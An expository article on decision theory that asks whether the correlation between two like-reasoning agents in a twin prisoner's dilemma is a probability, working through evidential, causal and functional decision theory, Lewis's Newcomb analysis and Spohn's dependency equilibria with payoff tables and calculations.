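# Whether the correlation between two agents' decisions is a probability

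## The twin prisoner's dilemma and what "correlation" can mean

The prisoner's dilemma with a twin is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. Two players who reason in the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must either cooperate or defect. Neither can send the other a message or affect the other's choice, but each has good grounds to expect the other to choose as it does. Writers on the problem usually call the two choices correlated. The usual case for cooperating depends on this correlation and weakens as the correlation does, but writers disagree about what the correlation is, and even about whether it comes in degrees.

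### The game and its payoffs

The prisoner's dilemma predates its twin version. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker supplied the story of the prison sentences to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the version in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the partner does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both confess. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting.

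The discussion below uses two payoff tables. Table A comes from Lewis (1979), *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*. Each player may take $1,000 or leave it, and receives a further $1,000,000 if and only if the other player leaves the $1,000. Taking the $1,000 is defecting. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses the same figures and, like the calculations here, treats dollars as utility, so that twice the money is worth exactly twice as much to the player. Table B uses the small numbers common in game theory. In each cell, the agent's own payoff comes first.

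**Table A**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

**Table B**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In both tables the agent earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In Table A the gain is always $1,000. In Table B it is 2 if the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 if the other defects (1 instead of 0). Whether the gain is constant determines whether a single number can measure how much correlation is enough.

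If the other player is a perfect twin, meaning a player who runs the same deterministic decision procedure on the same inputs, both must choose alike. That rules out two of the four cells and leaves a million each against a thousand each, or 3 against 1. Lewis credits the case of the twins to Robert Nozick, who had also introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresees that the agent will leave a visible thousand behind. Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same. The best way to predict an agent, he reasoned, is to make a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of the agent's situation and watch. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or an arrangement of beads on an abacus. It could also be a fellow prisoner, who already faces the same choice but is most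 likely not a very exact replica.

### Credence, and three rules of choice

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief in that proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a proposition is true, and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. On the standard view, credences should obey the axioms of probability, which require, among other things, that they sum to 1 over any set of possibilities of which exactly one is true.

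A conditional credence is a credence on the supposition that something else is true. The usual definition makes it a ratio. The credence in B given A is the credence in A and B together, divided by the credence in A. Two conditional credences carry most of the argument about twins, and they keep the same letters throughout:

- p is the agent's credence that the other cooperates, given that the agent itself cooperates;
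- r is the agent's credence that the other cooperates, given that the agent defects;
- d is the difference p − r.

Suppose an agent gives credence 0.4 to both cooperating, 0.4 to both defecting, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed outcomes. Its credence that it will cooperate is then 0.5, so p = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, r = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and d = 0.6. For a perfect twin, p = 1, r = 0 and d = 1. But d is not the chance of a match. An agent who thinks its partner habitually cooperates might have p = r = 0.95. If it cooperates, it can be nearly sure of a match, but its choice is no evidence about the partner's, so d = 0.

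Three theories give rules for acting on such beliefs. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Expected utility is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Against a perfect twin under Table A, cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the other agent's choice. If c is the agent's credence that the other cooperates, then under Table A cooperating is worth 1,000,000c and defecting is worth 1,000,000c + 1,000, so defecting is better by $1,000 whatever c is. Under Table B the values are 3c and 1 + 4c, so defecting is again better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls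 cooperation with a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign that the other will cooperate but does not cause the other to do so.

Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. A perfect twin computes the same function, so the agent cooperates. The agent also cooperates under EDT, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an example that has no twin, in which an agent may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. *Given that* she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But *if she were to* pick up the $1 in her actual situation, she would be poorer. EDT uses the "given that" kind of supposition, while CDT and FDT use the "if she were to" kind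 and differ over what else would change along with the act.

### Three things under one name

"Correlation" can mean a statistic over many cases, one agent's conditional credences about a single case, or a relation between two procedures. People arguing about twins easily switch from one meaning to another.

A statistical correlation is found by counting. Suppose a hundred pairs play the game. Fifty first players cooperate, and forty of their partners also cooperate. The other fifty defect, and ten of their partners cooperate. The partners' frequencies of cooperation are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, which anyone with the records can check. These frequencies describe the hundred pairs as a group, since any one pair has only the single outcome that occurred.

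An agent can have conditional credences without any records. Even one who faces a twin for the first and only time can have a p and an r, and may revise them after learning something new about the twin. These credences can also differ sharply from the statistics, as tossing a coin of unknown bias shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal decision theory uses the coin to separate evidence from influence: heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next, although the tosses do not affect each other. If an agent thinks the coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time, the agent's credence in heads on the second toss is 0.82 given heads on the first and 0.18 given tails, a difference of 0.64. But if somebody tosses that same coin in thousands of successive pairs, the two tosses in a pair will show no correlation, because the coin's bias is fixed and each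 toss is independent of the last. If somebody draws a fresh coin of unknown type for every pair, the corresponding difference in frequencies will be close to 0.64. The agent's credences about a single pair are the same in both cases. Which statistic they should match depends on which set of cases is chosen, and the single pair does not determine that choice.

In another sense, correlation is a relation between procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Both display 7336 because that is the only correct sum, and neither display causes the other. They contrast this with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation in the arithmetic case subjunctive dependence,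 which means that two systems compute the same function, so both would differ if its output did. Logical correlation is a more general term for a connection between two agents' choices that comes from how their procedures compute, without either choice causally influencing the other. The question is whether logical correlation is a probability.

None of these three implies another. Two perfect twins may both have d = 0, despite their identical procedures, if each believes it is playing a stranger picked at random. An agent persuaded that it faces a twin has p = 1 and r = 0, even if its opponent actually chooses by tossing a coin. And if a hundred pairs of perfect twins all cooperate, the records show no association between the players' choices, because there are no defectors to compare with the cooperators.

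Independence, like correlation, has several senses. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes logical independence (all four combinations of the two propositions and their negations are possible), probabilistic independence (learning one does not change the credence in the other) and causal independence (neither influences the other). Given the stipulation that two players are perfect twins, one cannot cooperate while the other defects, so their choices are not logically independent. Nor are they probabilistically independent for an agent who knows of the stipulation and is unsure how it will choose. They are still causally independent. EDT and CDT disagree about which kind of independence matters for choice.

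### How much correlation an evidential reasoner needs

Once p and r are in hand, EDT gives an exact threshold. Under Table A, an agent that cooperates gets $1,000,000 with probability p and otherwise nothing. An agent that defects gets $1,001,000 with probability r and otherwise $1,000. So:

- expected utility of cooperating = 1,000,000p
- expected utility of defecting = 1,001,000r + 1,000(1 − r) = 1,000,000r + 1,000

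Cooperating is better when 1,000,000(p − r) exceeds 1,000, that is, when d exceeds 0.001. According to EDT, an agent should give up the thousand even if it thinks that cooperating raises the chance that the other cooperates only from 50% to 50.2%.

Lewis reached the same result in a different way. He averaged two credences, that the other player will match the agent if the agent defects (1 − r) and that the other player will match if the agent cooperates (p). He called this average, which equals (1 + d)/2, the average estimated reliability. He showed that EDT and CDT conflict whenever it exceeds 0.5005, which is equivalent to d > 0.001. He concluded that even a very unreliable replica is enough to produce the conflict, so the two theories can disagree about ordinary prisoner's dilemmas between moderately similar people. Lewis himself thought that one should defect however alike the players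 are.

Table B sets a higher bar, and one of a different form. Cooperating is worth 3p. Defecting is worth 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r. The evidential reasoner therefore cooperates when 3p exceeds 1 + 4r. Writing p as r + d turns the condition into d > (1 + r)/3, so the difference that suffices depends on r. If r is 0, any d above one third is enough. If r is 0.5, d would have to exceed one half, which would put p above 1, so no correlation however strong makes cooperation worthwhile. Three cases with the same d show the effect:

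| p | r | d | Cooperating (3p) | Defecting (1 + 4r) | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | cooperate |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | defect |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 | defect |

In every row, the agent's cooperation raises the probability of the other's cooperation by 0.4, and Lewis's average is 0.7. The rows differ in how likely the other is to cooperate if the agent defects. Under Table B, the premium for defecting is larger against a cooperator than against a defector, so a partner who is likely to cooperate anyway makes defection more tempting. Under Table A the premium is constant, which is the only reason d alone was sufficient there. An evidential reasoner therefore generally needs to know p and r separately, not just that the two agents are "correlated to degree 0.4".

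Many discussions obscure this by assuming that the other agent is equally likely to match the agent's choice whichever choice that is. If s is the chance of a match, then p = s and r = 1 − s, so a single number is enough. The threshold for s is 0.5005 under Table A and 5/7, or about 0.71, under Table B. The textbook's prisoner, who is 80% confident that his partner will choose as he does, is an example. With the prison sentences given earlier, he can expect 2.4 years if he stays silent and 4 years if he confesses, so EDT favours silence. But the assumption of equal chances is strong. Someone may be nearly certain that a partner will match a defection but quite unsure that the same partner will match cooperation, because a slip in the partner's reasoning is more likely to end in defection than in cooperation.

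### The correlation coefficient

Statistics already has a standard measure of association between two yes-or-no variables, the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. One might hope that this is the number the word refers to. To compute it from an agent's credences, score cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Let q be the agent's credence that it will itself cooperate, and m its credence that the other will, so that m = qp + (1 − q)r. The coefficient is the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the credence that both cooperate minus the product of the separate credences, qp − qm, which simplifies to q(1 − q)d. The standard deviations are √(q(1 − q)) and √(m(1 − m)). Dividing gives:

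coefficient = d × √( q(1 − q) / (m(1 − m)) )

If the agent thinks both players are equally likely to cooperate, as is natural for near-twins, then m = q, the root is 1, and the coefficient is simply d. Even then, the coefficient alone does not determine what an evidential reasoner does. The players are equally likely to cooperate if p = 0.5, r = 0.1 and q = m = 1/6, or if p = 0.9, r = 0.5 and q = m = 5/6. The coefficient is 0.4 in both cases, but under Table B the evidential reasoner cooperates in one and defects in the other.

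If the agent thinks one player is more likely to cooperate than the other, the coefficient differs from d. For example, if p is still 0.5 and r is still 0.1, but the agent is 90% sure that it will cooperate, then m is 0.46 and the coefficient falls to about 0.24. The comparison that EDT makes does not change, because it depends only on p and r.

The coefficient is undefined if the agent is certain of either its own choice or the other's. If the agent is certain that it will cooperate, then q = 1, the covariance and the standard deviation of the agent's own score are both 0, and the formula gives 0/0. This certainty also leaves r undefined, because the ratio that defines r has the credence in defecting as its denominator. Mathematicians have generalized the ratio formula to allow conditioning on a proposition with zero credence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian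 Epistemology* explains. But for a simple choice between two acts, the generalization allows r to take any value, so the agent would have to get the value from somewhere else.

A deeper problem than the missing number is that an agent's credences about the two acts can fail to distinguish a twin from a stranger. Suppose the agent is certain that both players will cooperate. Its credences are the same whether the other player is a perfect twin, who would have defected had the agent's procedure led to defection, or a stranger who always cooperates and whom the agent could exploit for an extra $1,000. Yet if cooperating with a twin makes sense at all, the two cases call for different choices. Perfect twins run deterministic procedures, and an agent that can work out what its own procedure will do may well reach this kind of certainty.

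### Four answers

On one view, the correlation between two agents who reason alike and cannot affect each other is a credence, or rather the pair of credences p and r, held by one of the agents. Evidential decision theorists act on that pair, while most causal decision theorists grant that an agent may have these credences but deny that they are a reason to cooperate. Defenders of FDT locate the correlation in the two decision procedures, which they think either compute the same function or don't, whatever anyone believes about them. Work on programs that can read each other's code suggests a way to do without a number, since one program can cooperate after proving that the other will, or after simulating it. Correlation could also be a degree of similarity between two programs, which an outsider could measure by comparing their behavior or their code.

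## The view that correlation is a conditional credence

For an evidential decision theorist, to call Alice's choice correlated with Bob's is to describe somebody's credences about the two choices. The choices are correlated for Alice if p differs from r, that is, if she would expect something different of Bob on learning that she had cooperated than on learning that she had defected. Similar code, a shared upbringing or a common teacher can give her good reason to have such credences. On this view, these are her evidence that Bob will match her, and the correlation consists only in the credences.

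### Alice, Bob and four possible worlds

Martín Soto, who has written about cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other, gives an example that suits this view especially well. Alice and Bob are about to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each knows exactly which program the other runs, so Alice has no ordinary facts about Bob left to discover. But the two programs are about equally complex, so she cannot easily work out what Bob's will output. She does not know her own program's output either, since her deliberation is that program running. Her remaining uncertainty is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts she already has.

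Alice can still spread her credence over four possible worlds: CC, CD, DC and DD, with her own choice written first. Both programs are deterministic, so three of these worlds are mathematically impossible. She will learn which three after the game, but she cannot rule out any of the four before it.

The figures in the table below are illustrative. At first Alice gives each world a quarter of her credence. She then notices that the two programs have a similar logical structure, with loops of the same depth, and she moves some credence from the mixed worlds to CC and DD. Next she learns that the same training algorithm produced both programs, and she moves much more. Last, she finds that Bob's program defects whenever it throws an exception, an error that interrupts its normal run. She puts the chance of an exception at 20%, whatever she does.

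| What Alice has noticed | CC | CD | DC | DD | p | r | Cooperating (3p) | Defecting (1 + 4r) | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | defect |
| Similar loops | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.98 | 2.36 | defect |
| Same training | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 1.40 | cooperate |
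| Bob's exceptions | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 2.16 | 1.32 | cooperate |

The last two columns of numbers use the payoffs of Table B. The loops alone are too weak to make cooperation worthwhile, but the shared training is enough. In the fourth row, Alice thinks Bob is less likely to cooperate than before, but cooperating keeps most of its lead over defecting because an exception lowers r as well as p, which makes defecting less attractive too. An evidential reasoner in her position would defect only if the chance of an exception reached about 57%.

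It can look suspicious that two players with no contact should be able to cooperate at all, as if some hidden link connected the two rooms. Soto's answer is a remark he takes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo: "it's just your credences, bro!" Nothing passes between the rooms. Alice cooperates because she thinks CC and DD likely and the mixed worlds unlikely. If Bob's credences have the same shape, he cooperates as well, and if they don't, she may find herself cooperating alone. (Soto himself thinks that the view has a price, since nothing ever checks a credence about what would accompany the act that Alice does not perform.)

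This view easily accommodates imperfect similarity. Since p and r can take any values from 0 to 1, nobody has to decide how alike two programs must be to count as twins. In the perfect twin case, Alice gives no credence to the mixed worlds, so p = 1 and r = 0.

Alice also doesn't need a theory of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a program's output were different. Suppose her program outputs C. The supposition that it outputs D then contradicts a mathematical truth, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so she cannot work out from logic alone what Bob's program would do. An agent following FDT needs some other account of what would change, but Alice only has to divide one credence by another. She gives some credence to both DC and DD, and her relative confidence in them determines what she expects Bob to do if she defects. The method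 does require her to have credences about mathematical facts, including one about herself. Logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, is one attempt to describe what such credences should be like.

On this view, what Alice should do depends only on her beliefs and her payoffs. How she formed those beliefs affects only whether they are reasonable. Suppose her evidence misled her and Bob's program would have cooperated whatever she did. She cooperates and earns 3, when she could have earned 5 by defecting. The evidentialist would say that her belief was reasonable and she was unlucky, like someone who carries an umbrella on a day that stays dry. A critic will object that Alice made a deeper mistake, because she acted on a connection between her choice and Bob's that never existed.

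### Superrationality

An older argument reaches the same verdict from stronger premises. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the name "superrationality" for a way of reasoning about games that look the same from every player's side. If the problem has a correct answer, all the players, being rational, will find it and choose alike. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is better for everyone, so the correct answer must be to cooperate. Lawrence Davis had argued similarly in 1977. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) calls the underlying idea the "mirror principle", which says that any two people in the same decision situation act in the same way.

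Hofstadter's players have credences p = 1 and r = 0. They derive these values from assumptions, whereas Alice learns hers from the code, which is evidence about Bob. The assumptions are that the problem has exactly one rational answer, that both players can find it, that each knows this about the other, and that the game is symmetric, so the same answer means the same act. An evidentialist does not need these assumptions. If Alice suspects that Bob may make a mistake in the argument and defect, she lowers p and checks whether cooperating is still the better choice.

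Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, accepts the conclusion of the mirror argument but thinks the argument reaches it too quickly. The principle excludes the mixed outcomes, but mutual defection satisfies it as well as mutual cooperation, and standard game theory holds that two rational players will both defect. So the case for cooperation needs more than the mirror argument. It is also unclear how to apply the principle when the players' situations differ.

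### When both players reason this way

So far only Alice has done any reasoning. If Bob is an evidential reasoner too, and both know it, then her credences should fit the fact that each player will do whatever looks best given these credences. The credences in the third row of the table do not. There Alice gives credence 0.5 to her own defection, although she calculates that defecting is worth 1.4 and cooperating 2.7. Once she sees this, she should become almost certain that she will cooperate. If she keeps p at 0.9, she ends up with about 0.9 on CC and 0.1 on CD. These credences are stable for Alice but would not be for Bob. If he held them, he would be almost certain that Alice would cooperate whatever he did, so he would do best to defect.

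Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, introduced dependency equilibria to describe joint beliefs that are stable for both players. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation that no player has reason to depart from. The standard kind, Nash equilibrium, treats the players' choices as probabilistically independent, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only one is mutual defection. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the pairs of choices, such as CC and CD, that allows any dependence between the players' choices. For each player, any act with positive probability must have an expected utility, given that the player performs it, at least as high as that of any alternative, given that the player performs the alternative. Spohn interprets the probabilities as beliefs and does not think of the players as randomizing.

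Robert Aumann's earlier concept of correlated equilibrium also allows players' choices to be correlated, but it makes a different comparison. One can picture a mediator who draws a pair of choices at random and privately tells each player his or her part. A player who considers disobeying keeps the beliefs about the other player that he or she formed on hearing the instruction. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting, so the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. In a dependency equilibrium, by contrast, defecting would change what the player expects of the other.

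Mutual cooperation qualifies as a dependency equilibrium. If both players are certain to cooperate, r is undefined, so Spohn uses a sequence of distributions that approaches certainty. For example, DD can have probability ε, each mixed outcome ε², and CC the rest, where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.01, p is about 0.9999 and r is about 0.0099. Under Table B, cooperating is then worth almost exactly 3, and defecting is worth about 1.04. As ε shrinks to 0, the distribution approaches certainty of CC, and the two values approach 3 and 1. A distribution counts as a dependency equilibrium if at least one sequence of this kind leads to it and the condition holds in the limit.

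The limit of r depends on which sequence one picks. Suppose each player slips into defection independently, with probability ε. These distributions also approach certainty of CC, but r now approaches 1, because one player's slip is no evidence that the other slips. Defecting is then worth nearly 5, and the case for cooperating fails. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) proves that if a distribution meets the condition for a dependency equilibrium through a sequence in which the players' choices are always independent, it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Certainty of CC is not a Nash equilibrium, so no such sequence can support it.

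So it is not enough for two players to be sure that both will cooperate. They also need a belief about what a defection would indicate, although neither expects to defect. This belief distinguishes a perfect twin from a stranger who always cooperates. Spohn prefers to make it explicit by taking conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. Such a probability function, called a Popper measure, can include a value for r even when defecting has probability 0. This is a substantive addition to the evidentialist's view. The correlation is still a matter of credence, but the conditional credences cannot always be derived from unconditional ones.

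Spohn first had the idea in 1982 but dismissed it as nonsense, because two choices that depend on each other seem to form a causal loop. He later came to think that the dependence could reflect a common cause, since the players' beliefs and intentions may have influenced one another before they act. In *Dependency Equilibria*, a later manuscript with the same main title as Spohn's article, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus give the example of the two prisoners in the original story. The prisoners had plenty of occasions to form "entangled beliefs" during their long joint career, and they need not give these up when the police put them in separate cells.

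### Cooperation between distant agents

Treutlein applies dependency equilibria to agents who have no such history, in the setting of evidential cooperation in large worlds, an idea Caspar Oesterheld set out in 2017. The universe may be so large that it contains many agents who reason much as humans do but have different values, and who are too far apart to influence each other. If one agent gives some weight to the others' values, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do the same, and everyone may be better off. Treutlein models this as a game with many players, where each player's type fixes their values and circumstances. Players know their own type and have credences about everyone else's.

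Treutlein interprets his model's joint distribution over all the players' actions as "subjective credences". His reason is that if players in separate regions really randomized, the results would be independent, so the dependence in his model has to lie in what the players believe about each other.

One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma between two types. The compromise action gives 2 units of utility to every player of either type, the actor included. The selfish action gives 3 to every player of the actor's own type and nothing to the other type. Each of the other players is equally likely to be of either type, and players of the same type always act alike. Let k be the number of other players, and let p and r be a player's credences that those of the other type compromise, given that the player compromises or acts selfishly. Then:

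- expected utility of compromising = 2 + k + kp
- expected utility of acting selfishly = 3 + 1.5k + kr

With a single other player, compromising is worth at most 4 and acting selfishly at least 4.5, so no degree of correlation helps. With ten others and perfect correlation, compromising is worth 22 and acting selfishly 18, and universal compromise is a dependency equilibrium. In general, d has to exceed 1/2 + 1/k. The 1/k term comes from the player's own sacrifice, which matters less as the number of others grows. The 1/2 remains however large the world is, because a player who compromises must expect everyone of the same type to compromise too, and each of them then produces 2 for the player instead of 3.

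Similarity can also be a matter of degree. Treutlein considers players who are unsure whether another player reasons in the relevant way, and assumes that if the other player doesn't, the two players' choices are independent. The expected benefit from each type then shrinks in proportion to the doubt. He argues that adding this doubt changes nothing essential in the model, because lowering a player's credence in meeting a given type has the same effect.

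Spohn traces the dependence to past causal contact. Distant agents have had none, so Treutlein traces it to the similarity of their decision algorithms and situations. One could regard this as "a logical dependency", he writes, which needs no common cause, or one could count the similarity itself as an abstract common cause. Either way, a relation between procedures now explains why the credences are sensible. An evidentialist can accept this, since Alice's credences also rested on facts about loops and training. But the evidentialist will add that a player can act without knowing whether the relation holds exactly, or whether it is all-or-nothing, because credences can take account of that doubt like any other.

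### Too many equilibria

If many joint beliefs are stable, the theory does not determine which one the players should hold. Even the prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many stable joint beliefs. Spohn and colleagues use payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection; when only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. They find an equilibrium for every probability of cooperation from 0 to 1, and d is exactly one half in all of these equilibria where both acts have positive probability.

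Table B has a similar family. Let x be the probability that each player cooperates. Both acts can have positive probability only if they are equally good, so 3p = 1 + 4r. Since the two players are equally likely to cooperate, x = xp + (1 − x)r. Solving the two equations gives p = (1 + 3x)/(3 + x) and r = 2x/(3 + x).

| Probability that each cooperates (x) | p | r | Expected utility of either act |
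|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 1.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 2.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 2.60 |

The family ranges from mutual defection, worth 1 to each player, to mutual cooperation, worth 3. Two evidential reasoners could share any of these beliefs, and neither would have a reason to act differently.

Like prisoner's dilemmas, other games often have many dependency equilibria. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Sturmfels 2022) shows that for two players with two acts each, the equations that define these equilibria describe an elliptic curve, so there is a continuum of solutions. *Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners' dilemma* defines a related concept for players who cooperate because each believes that the other is similar, and it includes a case with three equilibria. Spohn proved that any pair of choices at least as good for both players as some Nash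 equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and Treutlein extended the result to many players who are unsure of each other's types.

Some of the equilibria are plainly bad. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each receive 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low", and nothing if they choose differently, so their interests coincide. But Spohn and colleagues point out that if each player is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do themselves, both acts are worth 0 and neither player can do better by switching. The belief is self-confirming, and both players receive nothing.

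Spohn answers the objection in an imagined dialogue with a sceptic. He replies that choosing among several equilibria is a problem throughout game theory, and that theories of bargaining should help with it here as they do elsewhere. The prisoner's dilemma is an easy case. Under Table B, no player can expect more than 3 in any dependency equilibrium. A player who has some chance of cooperating expects at most 3 from doing so, and in equilibrium no other act can be better. If a player is certain to defect, the partner can expect nothing from cooperating and will defect too, which leaves both with 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium. Spohn and colleagues note that a rule telling players to settle on an equilibrium that nobody can improve on without making somebody worse off would make cooperation rationally required, not just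 permitted. They leave the general problem of selection open, and admit that it "looks still more pressing" for dependency equilibria than for Nash equilibria.

Treutlein takes up the suggestion about bargaining. Distant agents cannot bargain, but they might all settle on the compromise that a well-known theory of bargaining recommends, because it stands out. He suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over what each would get without a deal. He shows that this solution is a dependency equilibrium if the outcome without a deal is a Nash equilibrium. But it isn't always stable, because some of the players can sometimes do better with a compromise among themselves. It also depends on what counts as the outcome without a deal, which isn't obvious for agents who have never met.

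Either rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that the correlation is a credence. Selecting a dependency equilibrium means selecting something to believe, and that a belief would leave both players better off is no evidence that it is true. Spohn's sceptic makes nearly the same complaint, that the players seem to choose their beliefs to maximize their expected utility. Spohn denies this, replying that the players believe in their common rationality, "and this belief has consequences". But the consequences include cooperation only if being rational already includes picking the best equilibrium and expecting the other player to pick it too, which is close to what Hofstadter assumed at the start. Treutlein grants that assuming all the players share the same beliefs about one another is too strong, unless something such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation aligns those beliefs.

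Alice was in a better position because she had evidence about Bob in particular. Her knowledge of the two programs gave her reasons for her values of p and r that did not depend on what she would gain by holding them. An evidentialist does better to use dependency equilibrium as a test of whether two players' beliefs are consistent with each other, and to rely on evidence like Alice's to decide which beliefs to hold. When two players know only that both are rational, mutual defection and mutual cooperation both pass the test.

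## The view that the correlation is a credence but no reason to cooperate

A causal decision theorist can accept everything Alice believes about Bob, including p = 0.9 and r = 0.1, and still tell her to defect. On this view p and r are good credences, and an onlooker betting on the game should use them. They don't help Alice choose, because her choice would be evidence about Bob's but wouldn't affect it. Orthodox game theorists also recommend defecting, though some add that a game in which both players must choose alike is not a prisoner's dilemma.

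### From Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, the agent may take only the closed box or also take the box with the visible $1,000. Taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it contains $1 million. But the predictor has already filled that box or left it empty, and either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

Lewis showed that Table A has the same structure by stating each problem in three clauses. The first two clauses are the same in both problems. The agent can take or leave a thousand, and may also get a million but can't now affect whether that happens. The third clause differs. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the million if and only if somebody predicts that the agent will leave the thousand. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent gets it if and only if the other prisoner leaves his own thousand.

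Lewis then removed from the prediction everything he considered inessential. It could be made before, during or after the choice, provided that the choice could not affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all. A machine could pay out the million according to the outcome of some process from which a person *could* predict the choice, whether or not anyone does. A replica of the agent facing the same choice provides such a process, and the other prisoner can serve as the replica. The third clause of the prisoner's dilemma is therefore a special case of the third clause of Newcomb's problem, and the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

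Under Table A, EDT and CDT recommend different choices whenever the replica's average estimated reliability exceeds 0.5005, so even a poor replica is enough to make them disagree. In general, the threshold is half the sum of 1 and the ratio of the small prize to the large one, so it rises as the prizes get closer in size. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, gives a case where the large prize is only $1,100 and the small one is still $1,000, which raises the threshold to about 0.9545.

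Lewis called taking the thousand "ratting" because he considered it rational. He granted that prisoners who don't rat will probably get their million, and that they are justified in believing so. He would still rat, however alike the two prisoners were and however certain they were of choosing alike, because a prisoner "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". He added that two people could also choose alike because they were prone to the same irrationality. Because prisoner's dilemmas are common in ordinary life, he thought nobody could dismiss Newcomb's problem as a fantasy.

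### How p and r drop out

EDT and CDT can both compute expected utility by weighting each outcome by the credence in the state of the world that produces it. This works only if the states are independent of the acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She lists two states, passing and failing, notices that she has more fun in either if she doesn't study, and decides not to. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely.

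Each side accuses the other of a mistake like the student's. The evidentialist says Alice may not treat "Bob cooperates" and "Bob defects" as her two states, because her own choice is evidence about which is true. The causalist sees nothing wrong with these states, because Alice's choice has no effect on Bob, whereas the student's choice affects whether she passes.

The causal calculation therefore divides the possibilities by what Bob does and weights them by c, Alice's unconditional credence that he cooperates. Under Table B, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting 1 + 4c, so defecting gains her 1 + c. Game theorists say that defecting dominates cooperating, meaning that it is better whatever Bob does. The calculation depends on p and r only through c, which equals qp + (1 − q)r, where q is Alice's credence that she will cooperate. But the gain is positive for every value of c.

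The table below keeps p at 0.9 and r at 0.1 and varies only how inclined Alice is to cooperate.

| q | c | EDT: cooperating | EDT: defecting | CDT: cooperating | CDT: defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.70 | 1.40 | 0.54 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.70 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.70 | 1.40 | 2.46 | 4.28 |

As Alice becomes more inclined to cooperate, she grows more confident that Bob will cooperate, which strengthens the causal case for defecting. In other problems, such changes in confidence can change what CDT recommends. In a story retold in the textbook, a man flees from Damascus to Aleppo to escape Death, who has predicted where he will go. Whichever city the man favours, he has reason to prefer the other. This cannot happen to Alice, because defecting is better for her at every value of c.

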